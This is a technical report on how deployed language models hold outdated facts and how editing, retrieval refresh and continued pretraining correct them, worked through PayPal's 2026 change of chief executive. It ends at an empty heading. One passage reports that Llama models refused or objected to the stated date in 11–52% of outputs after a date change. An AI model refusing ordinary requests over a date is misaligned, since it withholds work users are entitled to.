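# Keeping deployed AI models accountable for facts that change after training

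## How deployed models come to hold outdated facts

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A developer trains the model on a very large body of text that ends on some date, then releases it, and people use it for a year or more. Almost everything the model can state about the world comes from that text, but the world keeps changing after the text ends. Companies replace their chief executives, legislatures amend laws, and provinces merge. Every model in use therefore holds some stale facts, which are statements that were true at the time of training but no longer are.

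Developers have three main ways to correct outdated facts. They can edit the model's weights to replace chosen facts, give the model current documents to read before it answers, or train it further on newer text. Which of these works depends a good deal on where the outdated fact is stored, and a deployed system often stores the same fact in several places.

### A fact and its dates

PayPal, the American payments company, changed its chief executive in early 2026. Alex Chriss had been appointed with effect from 27 September 2023 (PayPal, 2023). On 3 February 2026, the company announced that Enrique Lores would take over on 1 March (PayPal, 2026). PayPal's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the securities regulator, shows that Chriss had already left the post on 2 February and that Jamie Miller, then the finance and operating chief, filled it in the meantime.

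| Chief executive of PayPal | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Chriss | 27 September 2023 | 2 February 2026 |
| Jamie Miller (interim) | 2 February 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Enrique Lores | 1 March 2026 | still in office in September 2026 |

The source for the last entry is Economía Digital's *Enrique Lores, jefe de PayPal, el ejecutivo español mejor pagado* (2026), a profile from 11 September. Other facts changed with this one. Lores had chaired PayPal's board and run the computer maker HP, and David Dorman replaced him as chair. Miller's old title has since become outdated too, because PayPal named her successor as finance chief on 20 November, according to Reuters' *PayPal names Claire Bramley as chief financial officer* (2026).

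The table is close to the formal definition in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which treats a fact as a subject and a relation (here PayPal and "chief executive") together with a list of triples, each containing a holder, a start date and an end date. A holder is the right answer during the validity period, which runs from the start date up to, but not including, the end date. Under this definition, "Who runs PayPal?" has no answer without a date, and in everyday use the implied date is today.

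A validity period also differs from the date on a document. The headline of the 3 February press release announced Lores's appointment, but the correct answer was still Miller for the next 26 days. A system that treated the newest document as current would have been wrong that whole time.

### How the weights hold a fact

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. No single weight contains the fact that Alex Chriss runs PayPal. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to add knowledge to language models, builds on a 2021 account by Geva and colleagues in which the model's feed-forward layers work as key-value memories.

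A feed-forward layer consists mainly of two matrices. As the model processes a word, its internal state is a list of numbers, x. The layer compares x with each row of the first matrix (the keys, k) and, where the match is strong, adds the corresponding row of the second (the values, v) to the state. The output is the sum over all rows of f(x·k) v, where f damps the weak matches. After the words "The chief executive of PayPal is", some keys match the combination of company and role, and their values push the prediction toward "Alex". Meng and colleagues later traced factual predictions mainly to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, which several editing methods target.

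On this view, a model's weights hold a tendency to continue a given text in a certain way, and they have no equivalent of the date columns in the table above. The model will tend to favor a name that appeared in two and a half years of news coverage over one that appeared only in the last few weeks of the training text, regardless of which is current.

### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date that its training text covers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes both this date and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Such a gap is unsurprising,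 because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered.

Tests also show that a model's knowledge can thin out before its stated cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public in that month. Models answered without search. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy, with a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% on questions about January 2025 to 27.2% on those about February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary matches the stated cutoff of June 2026, but accuracy began to slip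 on questions about October 2025, eight months earlier.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff can also differ from the measured one. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues estimate that the knowledge of both models ends in June. The estimate for Sol is less certain, varying between March and June when they resampled the questions. They tested only financial facts, half of them market movements and individual asset prices, and results may differ for changes that made headlines. Still, finding knowledge past the stated cutoff is consistent with *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months beyond that date. The paper proposes the release date as a safe upper bound, unless the developer later updates the standing instructions that accompany the model.

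Asking a model for its training cutoff is an unreliable way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs, the dates models give when asked, and test results for an earlier generation of models. Claude Sonnet 4's developer stated a cutoff of January 2025, but the model gave April 2024, and the test found breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024.

The facts in a single model can date from different years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models of the OLMo-2 family, whose training text ends around 2023, on 18 regularly changing facts, each phrased three ways. Within the same model, some answers fitted that year and others were years older. These models have one and seven billion parameters (individual weights), so their answers may well vary more in age than those of large commercial systems.

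Current models can give outdated answers even when their training cutoff is later than the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative units. Most models that gave the new answer when a question named the reform gave the old one when it didn't. For one group of abolished units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89–100% of cases when the prompt had no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6–70% of cases, and in 0–38% when the prompt had a date after the reform. The paper tentatively attributes the outdated answers to the abundance of text about the old administrative map.

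Release schedules add to the problem because models with different cutoffs are in service at the same time. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic listed four models: Claude Fable 5.1 (cutoff June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 (January 2026) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (February 2025). The cutoffs for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 fall before Chriss's departure, and those for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 fall after Lores's arrival. By October Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a June 2026 cutoff for every model in the current line-up, but older models stay in service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's training data ends in January 2026, it was released on 9 June, and it will be retired no sooner than June 2027. Its training data was already out of date about who runs PayPal when it was released.

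### Three kinds of wrong answer

Researchers can sort a model's wrong answers by cause if they know the model's training cutoff and the period during which each fact was true. Elbadry and colleagues say a fact has drifted for a model when the correct answer at the model's cutoff differs from the correct answer now. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022.

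Stale recall means answering with a formerly correct value of a fact that has changed since training. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, who was governor at its cutoff, instead of Shapiro. A model may also give a value that was already out of date at its cutoff. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, who had left the club well before September 2022. Elbadry and colleagues classify these two cases separately, but both are stale recall as defined here.

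A confabulation is an answer that was never correct. For example, the model named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva, but he does not appear in the list of the club's coaches. The correct answer was Jelavić. If the list omitted a former coach, an answer naming him would be wrongly labeled a confabulation.

An anachronism is an error in which a model gives an outdated value for a fact that has not changed since training. One model, when asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, answered Toshiba. Sharp owned it by then, and the model's training text extended two years past 2020, so the training cutoff cannot have caused the error.

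The same wrong answer can be a different kind of error depending on which model gave it. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 who runs PayPal, and the model answers Chriss. If the model is Claude Sonnet 5, which has a January cutoff, the error is stale recall, because the model lacks newer information. If it is Claude Opus 5, which has a May cutoff, the error is an anachronism, because the training text covers the change but the model still gives the older name. More such text might do little for Opus 5, but a date in the prompt might help.

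The sorting is only as reliable as the cutoff date it uses. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff of 16 February 2026 falls in Miller's four weeks. If that date is right, the fact has drifted for Sol and "Chriss" is stale recall, but if the measured boundary in June is more accurate, the same answer is an anachronism. The two are hard to tell apart near the cutoff, so an investigator should probably test for both. Elbadry and colleagues devised the scheme to train a drift probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activations for signs of an outdated fact.

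### Copies outside the weights

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have moved knowledge and skills out of a deployed assistant's model weights and into the surrounding software, including memory that persists between sessions. Each place where knowledge is stored can keep its own copy of a fact.

A model can pick up outdated facts from text placed in its input. The most familiar source is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents or search results. A company's document collection may contain both a 2024 supplier profile that names Alex Chriss and a 2026 contract that names Lores. Another source is agent memory, the notes an AI system saves from earlier sessions and reads again later. A note such as "address the letter to Alex Chriss" was correct when the system wrote it in December 2025 but may be outdated when the system rereads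 it. Systems also save time by keeping cached summaries of longer documents. These are easy to overlook because replacing a document doesn't update a summary made from the old version.

Prompts also contain facts that can go out of date, such as a chief executive's name that an operator typed into the standing instructions of a customer-service assistant. Some prompts even state the model's own training cutoff. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around every conversation, and found that the one for Meta's Llama models prints a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. Templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 models also pair a cutoff with a date. Such lines can affect behaviour. Wherever a change of date lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by ten points or more, 11–52% of their outputs contained refusals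 or objections to the date. If someone trains such a model further on text from 2026 but forgets to update the template, the prompt will misstate the model's cutoff.

### Three remedies

Model editing changes a small part of the weights, or attaches a small extra component, so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen fact. In a method called ROME, an engineer specifies the subject, the relation and the new value, and an algorithm calculates a change to one feed-forward matrix that produces this value while disturbing other outputs as little as possible. Its successor, MEMIT, handles thousands of facts at once. Editing takes little compute and no training run, so checking the result is likely to be the slowest step. Wang and colleagues rate editing well for precision and efficiency, but poorly for large bodies of new material. It also requires access to the weights, which customers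 of a closed commercial model do not have. An engineer who has saved the original weights can restore them. Removing one early edit after many others have been made is harder to do cleanly, because the algorithm calculated the later edits with the first in place.

In retrieval refresh, the operator keeps the documents current by adding, re-dating, replacing or withdrawing them, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A single change takes little work and can take effect with the next question, once the search index includes it. However, each question requires a search and a longer input, and the collection needs continuing maintenance. Of the three remedies Wang and colleagues compare, only retrieval works when the operator can reach the model solely through its developer's interface. To undo a change, the operator has to restore the earlier document and any summaries and notes the system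 derived from it in the meantime. The old value stays in the weights and can still appear in answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a deployed assistant that still named Chriss after a web search.

Continued pretraining resumes the original next-word training on newer text. It is one form of continual learning, which means updating a model repeatedly while trying to preserve what it has already learned. It can change any of the weights and absorb months of news at once, including changes that nobody thought to list. For the same reason, developers cannot aim it precisely at a single fact. It needs the most computing of the three methods and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. Developers counter this with replay, which mixes some of the old text in with the new. Hou and colleagues cite a replay recipe that kept forgetting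 close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters. Users of a commercial model have to wait for the next release, however the developer produces it. Li and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2025 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to a year later. The only dependable way to undo the training is to restore the previous version of the whole model, which also discards every other update.

### What accountability means here

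In the rest of this report, an operator is accountable for a changed fact if it can show which fact changed, what source supports the change, when it corrected the system, and that the correction took effect. For PayPal, the first two are easy to show. The CEO changed from Chriss to Miller on 2 February 2026 and from Miller to Lores on 1 March, and the source is the regulatory filing. The operator's own records give the date of the correction. Users may have received the wrong name between the change and the correction.

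The remedies differ in how much of such a record they leave. A document store can log each replacement with its source and time, and an editing tool can log each edit. Continued pretraining produces new weights and a list of the text used, but nobody can tell from these whether the model now answers "Lores". The fourth item needs tests under all three remedies, because a log entry proves only that someone made a change. A convincing test would ask the question in several phrasings, with and without a date, and would cover the memory notes, prompts and summaries as well as the model.

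## What a correction should change and what it should leave alone

When PayPal changed its chief executive, the right answers to some questions changed, others stayed the same, and a few could not be determined from the change alone. A corrected model can change too many answers or too few, so anyone testing a correction has to sort the questions into these three groups first. The table does this for one new fact, that Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive on 1 March 2026, and assumes the questions are asked in December 2026.

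| Question | Effect of the new fact |
|---|---|
| Which company does Enrique Lores run? | Changes to PayPal |
| Who runs PayPal Holdings, Inc.? | Changes to Lores |
| Which computer maker did PayPal's chief executive run before? | Changes to HP |
| Who runs the payments company that eBay spun off in 2015? | Changes to Lores |
| Who ran PayPal in 2025? | Stays Alex Chriss |
| In which year did eBay spin off PayPal? | Stays 2015 |
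| What is the capital of France? | Stays Paris |
| Who chairs PayPal's board? | Not settled |
| What is PayPal's strategy? | Not settled |

The question about Lores reverses the new fact, and "PayPal Holdings, Inc.", the company's legal name, is an alias. The questions about HP and eBay are multi-hop, which means they require another fact as well as the new one. A model that never learned that Lores ran HP will fail the HP question however good the correction was.

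Lores's appointment as chief executive doesn't by itself answer the question about the board. He was the chair before the appointment, and some people hold both posts. David Dorman did replace him as chair, but a tester has to learn that separately.

### Four measures of a correction

Researchers usually judge a corrected model by four numbers, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Write f(x) for the original model's answer to question x, and f′(x) for the corrected model's answer. For a set S of questions, each with a right answer y, the corrected model's accuracy is

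A(S) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[f′(x) = y]

Here |S| is the number of questions, the sum runs over all of them, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The measures are then:

- Reliability = A(E), where E contains the questions used to make the correction, such as "Who is the chief executive of PayPal?"
- Generalization = A(N), where N contains rephrasings, such as "Who heads PayPal these days?"
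- Portability = A(D), where D contains dependent questions, such as those about HP and eBay.
- Locality = (1/|O|) Σ 1[f′(x) = f(x)], where O contains questions that the correction should not affect.

A model scores well on locality when its answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong. Suppose a tester includes "Who is PayPal's finance chief?" in O. A model that still answers Jamie Miller gets full credit, although PayPal has since named her successor.

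A careless choice of O can also hide damage. An edit that made the model answer "Lores" to any question about who has ever run PayPal would score perfectly on reliability and generalization, and on locality too if O contained only questions about other companies. Ren and colleagues add a test of mathematical reasoning, since questions about facts would not reveal damage to that ability. They also point out that many earlier studies left out portability.

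### Six tests of the ripple effect

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests dependent questions separately to show which ones a model gets wrong, which a single portability score does not do. It represents a model's knowledge as triples (e, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces o with a new object o*. The ripple effect is the set of triples that the model would then have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and the edit's severity is the size of that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, because it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer triples.

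The RippleEdits benchmark contains about 5,000 edits and checks facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. In its running example, a made-up edit gives Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should happen | Example with Prince | Counterpart for PayPal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule about the relation change too | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | The company that Lores runs is PayPal |
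| Compositionality I | (e, r, o*) combines with a fact about the new object, (o*, r′, z*), to give z* | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | PayPal's chief executive previously ran HP |
| Compositionality II | A fact about another subject, (e′, r′, e), combines with (e, r, o*) to give o* | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Lores runs the company that eBay spun off in 2015 |
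| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject lead to the same answer | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling | Lores runs PayPal Holdings, Inc. |
| Preservation | Where a relation allows several objects, the existing ones remain | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | Chriss is still among the people who have run PayPal |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected relations of the same subject stay as they were | Prince's mother is the same | The year of the spin-off is the same |

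The editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tried did poorly on most of these criteria. None of the six criteria covers a question such as "Who ran PayPal in 2025?", because the triples carry no dates. Preservation comes closest, but it applies only to relations that can have several objects at once. A tester could use the dated triples of Elbadry and colleagues to add a check that every answer about a time before the change stays the same.

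### The frame problem

Researchers encountered the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what stays the same when something changes, long before there were language models. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would reach its goal. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in a telephone book and then makes the call. To complete the proof, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone does not guarantee this. With n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might have to write n × m such premises.

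STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, avoided most of these premises by convention. As Almeida and Casals (2026) explain in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, each action came with a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and all other facts stayed. To record PayPal's change of chief executive on 1 March, the program would delete Miller and add Lores. But if the database also contained the instruction "address letters to Miller", that would stay unless somebody had listed it for deletion.

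*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which must replace outdated facts and keep the rest. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to separate facts that had changed from those that had not, so that they could score an updating method on both.

### Rational belief revision

Philosophers and logicians have asked how a perfectly rational person would take in a new fact. The standard answer is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. A person's beliefs form a set of sentences K that already includes everything that follows from them. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision,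 K * p, adds p while keeping the set consistent, and it combines the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, the person first gives up whatever implies that p is false, and then adds p. Suppose K contains "Chriss runs PayPal" and "PayPal has one chief executive at a time". Together these imply that Lores does not run PayPal. Someone who learns that Lores does run it has to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic does not determine which, since some companies have joint chief executives. The model ranks beliefs by how much they explain and how informative they are. The general rule ranks higher, so the person gives up the belief about Chriss.

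The model also lists conditions that any rational revision must meet. Success requires the revised set to include the new belief, which is similar to reliability. Closure requires the set to include everything that follows from it, which is portability without any errors. No condition corresponds to locality. A person who met a contradiction could satisfy every condition by discarding all earlier beliefs and keeping only the new belief and its consequences. This person would forget the capital of France on learning about Lores. Leaving unrelated facts alone is therefore a separate requirement from consistency, and logicians have since proposed extra conditions that protect irrelevant beliefs.

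Logicians also distinguish revision, which handles new information about an unchanged world, from updating, which handles a change in the world. If PayPal's 2023 announcement had been a hoax and Chriss had never held the job, the right response would be revision, and the answer to who ran PayPal in 2025 would have to change. Since he held the job and then left, the right response is an update, and the answer for 2025 stays the same. One way to represent an update is to attach a time to each sentence. "Chriss runs PayPal, 2025" and "Lores runs PayPal, December 2026" do not conflict, so only the assumption that Chriss stayed in the job has to be dropped. An edit that consists of a bare triple does not distinguish revision from updating.

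### Keeping a record of reasons

Another limitation of the AGM model is that, as Almeida and Casals note, it treats derived beliefs like any others and keeps no record of where a belief came from. Earlier systems, beginning with Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, do keep this record. Each belief is a node with the status IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted), and each derived belief has one or more justifications, which list the beliefs that support it.

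Suppose an assistant that writes a company's letters holds three beliefs:

1. Chriss runs PayPal.
2. Letters to a supplier go to its chief executive.
3. The letter to PayPal goes to Chriss.

Beliefs 1 and 2 together justify belief 3. When the operator withdraws belief 1, the system marks it OUT, follows the link to belief 3, finds no other justification, and marks belief 3 OUT as well. If Chriss had also asked for a personal copy, belief 3 would have a second justification and would stay IN.

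Lyu and Wang (2026), in *From Events to Reasoning*, describe a modern system that works in a similar way. It stores when each fact took effect, when the system recorded it and when it stopped being true. It also treats a withdrawn fact differently from a disproved one. Once belief 1 is withdrawn, the system has no answer to who should get the letter, but it doesn't conclude that Chriss should not get it. The design also guards against circular support. In a deployed assistant, a memory note might rest on a cached summary written from the same note, and each would then justify keeping the other. The system handled all six of its fact-change tests correctly, but the tests started from facts already in structured form. Extracting facts and their dependencies from ordinary text is a separate and probably harder problem.

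A language model's weights contain no such records. The training text may have described Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in one place and PayPal's chief executive as a former manager at the software company Intuit in another. The model may have learned these as separate associations. If it did, correcting the first will not necessarily affect the second. The documents and notes around a model are a better place for justifications, because ordinary software can store and follow the links.

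A model might still have learned during training how to revise what it has stored. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that editing uses any such ability. Next-word training on a fixed body of text doesn't require a model to bring old answers into line with new facts, and they see no reason why a few more steps of similar training on one sentence would. They do mention a finding that suggests otherwise, that during further training models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative.

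*AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. The models nearly always accepted the new statement and stayed consistent, but they often changed more than they needed to. After several successive revisions, they kept retracted statements and dropped unaffected ones. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

### When an edit has no right result

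Hase and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect editing method. To grade an edit, a tester needs the right answer to every question that depends on it, but these questions often have no right answer.

One reason is that a new fact can be true in several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister might live in any of many other places. Philosophers have tried to pick the possible world most similar to the actual one, but they don't agree on how to measure similarity.

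Even when a new fact is clear, the conclusions it supports depend on what else one believes. Two people could read about Lores's appointment and reasonably expect different strategies from him because they judge his years at HP differently. A model has background beliefs too, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had taken them into account. Some consequences are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

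Finally, an edit usually comes without a source, a date or a surrounding conversation, so there is no basis for deciding whether a model should accept it. A typical edit consists only of the prompt "The Space Needle is in" and the answer "London". AGM's Success condition would require the model to accept the edit, but a public chatbot should sometimes resist a user's false claim.

The objection is strongest for invented facts, which many editing studies use. When a fact has really changed, the consequences can be looked up. We can find out who replaced Lores as PayPal's chair without working out which possible world is most similar to ours. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing with facts from after a model's training cutoff, though they question whether such facts represent older misunderstandings well. RippleEdits includes both invented facts and real ones that people had recently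 added to the database Wikidata.

A fuller description of the change also settles many of the remaining cases. For PayPal, it would include the old and new chief executives, the dates, Miller's four weeks as interim chief, the new chair and the regulatory filing. The dates show that this is an update, so the answer for 2025 stays the same. The filing gives an operator a reason to accept the change over a user's unsupported claim. An experiment by Hase and colleagues supports the general point. They trained a small model on text about an artificial world and specified how its facts depended on one another, such as how a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. These rules let them calculate the right probability for each dependent fact after an edit.

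Hase and colleagues also ask whether language models have beliefs of their own or imitate many different authors. An operator can leave that question open, because the four measures depend only on the model's answers.

The question about PayPal's strategy remains open, since even a complete record of the appointment would not answer it. Testers should keep such questions out of the portability score, because scoring them would require inventing a right answer. Testers can still ask these questions separately, to check that the corrected model does not present a guess about Lores's plans as a consequence of his appointment.

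## How weight editing works and what its mathematics predicts

A weight edit is a linear algebra operation, and its formula predicts which other answers it will disturb. An edit affects questions that the model represents in a similar way, even if they are unrelated to the corrected fact. It does not change a fact merely because that fact follows from the correction. The main line of development runs from ROME (2022) through MEMIT (2022) to AlphaEdit (2024), and several editing methods from 2026 build on these.

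### The layer as a store of keys and values

The 2021 account of feed-forward layers treats each row of the first matrix as a key. ROME instead defines the key, k, as the whole list of numbers that the first matrix and the damping function after it produce from the model's internal state. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the state. Editing a fact means changing W so that one key gives a new value.

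The editor also has to know which layer to change and where in the sentence to read the key. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated this by running GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 facts. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last fragment of the name, recovered 8.7 points. ROME therefore reads the key at that fragment, in one middle layer.

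For PayPal, an engineer would run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "PayPal" and average the keys to get k₁. The engineer would then search for a value v₁ that makes "Lores" the likely continuation of "The chief executive of PayPal is" but barely changes how the model continues "PayPal is a". Because k₁ comes from the company's name, the model computes nearly the same key for a question about PayPal's headquarters and retrieves the new value there too, so only the choice of v₁ protects its answers to such questions.

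### ROME's update

Let the columns of K₀ be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V₀ their values. ROME looks for the new matrix Ŵ that

minimizes ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² subject to Ŵk₁ = v₁

In words, the new pair must be exact, and the old pairs should change as little as possible. The derivation assumes that training left W at the best fit to the old pairs, so that WC = V₀K₀ᵀ. Here C = K₀K₀ᵀ is the keys' covariance (without subtracting their average), which records how strongly the keys use each dimension and which dimensions they use together. Adding a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

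ŴC = V₀K₀ᵀ + λk₁ᵀ = WC + λk₁ᵀ

Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Ŵ = W + λk₁ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint Ŵk₁ = v₁ then determines λ, and the result is

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Nobody can list every key that a model has learned, so researchers estimate C by running Wikipedia text through the model. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one update. It moves the output for any other key k by s(k) × (v₁ − Wk₁), where

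s(k) = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The number s(k) measures how far the edit spreads. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that does not overlap with it.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself. The edit gives the key k₁ = (1, 0) the new value v₁ = (0, 1). The difference v₁ − Wk₁ is (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The labels in the table are only for illustration.

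| Key | What it might stand for | Output before | s(k) | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | PayPal | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | A similar payments company | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1) | Enrique Lores | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |

The similar company should have kept its old output, but it receives 80% of the change. The key for Lores does not change, although the answer to "Which company does Enrique Lores run?" should. The formula does not represent the logical link between the two facts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that a fact and its reverse need two separate edits.

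The edit's side effects depend on the covariance. If the two dimensions tend to occur together, so that C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, s falls to 0.5 for the similar company but becomes −0.5 for Lores, whose output changes to (0.5, 0.5). The model's answer about Lores may now change, even though the edit involves no inference about him.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, and two of them probably seldom overlap as much as those in the table. Meng and colleagues tested how much edits spread using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, each with questions about nearby subjects for which the old answer is still right. A single ROME edit had only a small effect on these questions. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one on 78.1% of them before editing and 75.4% afterward.

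### Many edits at once

Repeating ROME does much more harm. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model then gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

Their own method, MEMIT, puts all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and their values into V₁, and minimizes the combined error on old and new pairs:

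‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

Writing Ŵ = W + Δ and setting the derivative to zero gives

(W + Δ)(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old pairs, WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, leaves Δ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the change still needed for each new fact, the batch formula is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In practice, C is the average covariance multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit preserves the old pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the new pair to be stored exactly, while MEMIT allows some error.

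In the example, with C again the identity, MEMIT makes only half the change, so the edited key returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The similar company's output also moves half as far as before, to (0.4, 1). To write each fact more fully, MEMIT spreads it over several layers (six in GPT-J) and recalculates the keys after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters what the next receives. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their rephrasings correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as before the edits.

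### Protecting chosen keys

AlphaEdit adds a guarantee for keys that the engineer chooses to protect. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in K₀ and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the directions that these keys use. They keep only the directions that the keys hardly use, with eigenvalues below 0.01, as the columns of a matrix U. The projection P = UUᵀ removes everything else. Since PK₀ is approximately zero, a change of the form ΔP has almost no effect on the output for a protected key. The update is

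ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

Suppose the engineer in the example protects the similar company's key, (0.8, 0.6), so that its output stays exactly the same. The output for the edited key then changes by only 26% of the intended amount, to about (0.74, 0.26), and the output for Lores, which is unprotected, moves to about (0.35, 0.65). Making the full edit would move Lores's output even further, to (1.33, −0.33). A real layer has far more room than this two-dimensional example, but a protected key still limits which changes the editor can make.

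The measured results fit these predictions. After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model rated the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% under MEMIT. This is a weaker test than reliability, because the model need not give the new answer. On questions about nearby subjects, its score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The guarantee doesn't rule out this drop, because it covers only the sampled keys, not every similar one. It also covers only a single layer's response to a fixed key, and edits to earlier layers change the keys that later layers receive.

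Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also reduced the models' general skills and changed which requests they refused. Results were uneven on newer small models, which the researchers attribute partly to differences in layer design. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the score for nearby subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0% after editing.

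### What newer editors changed

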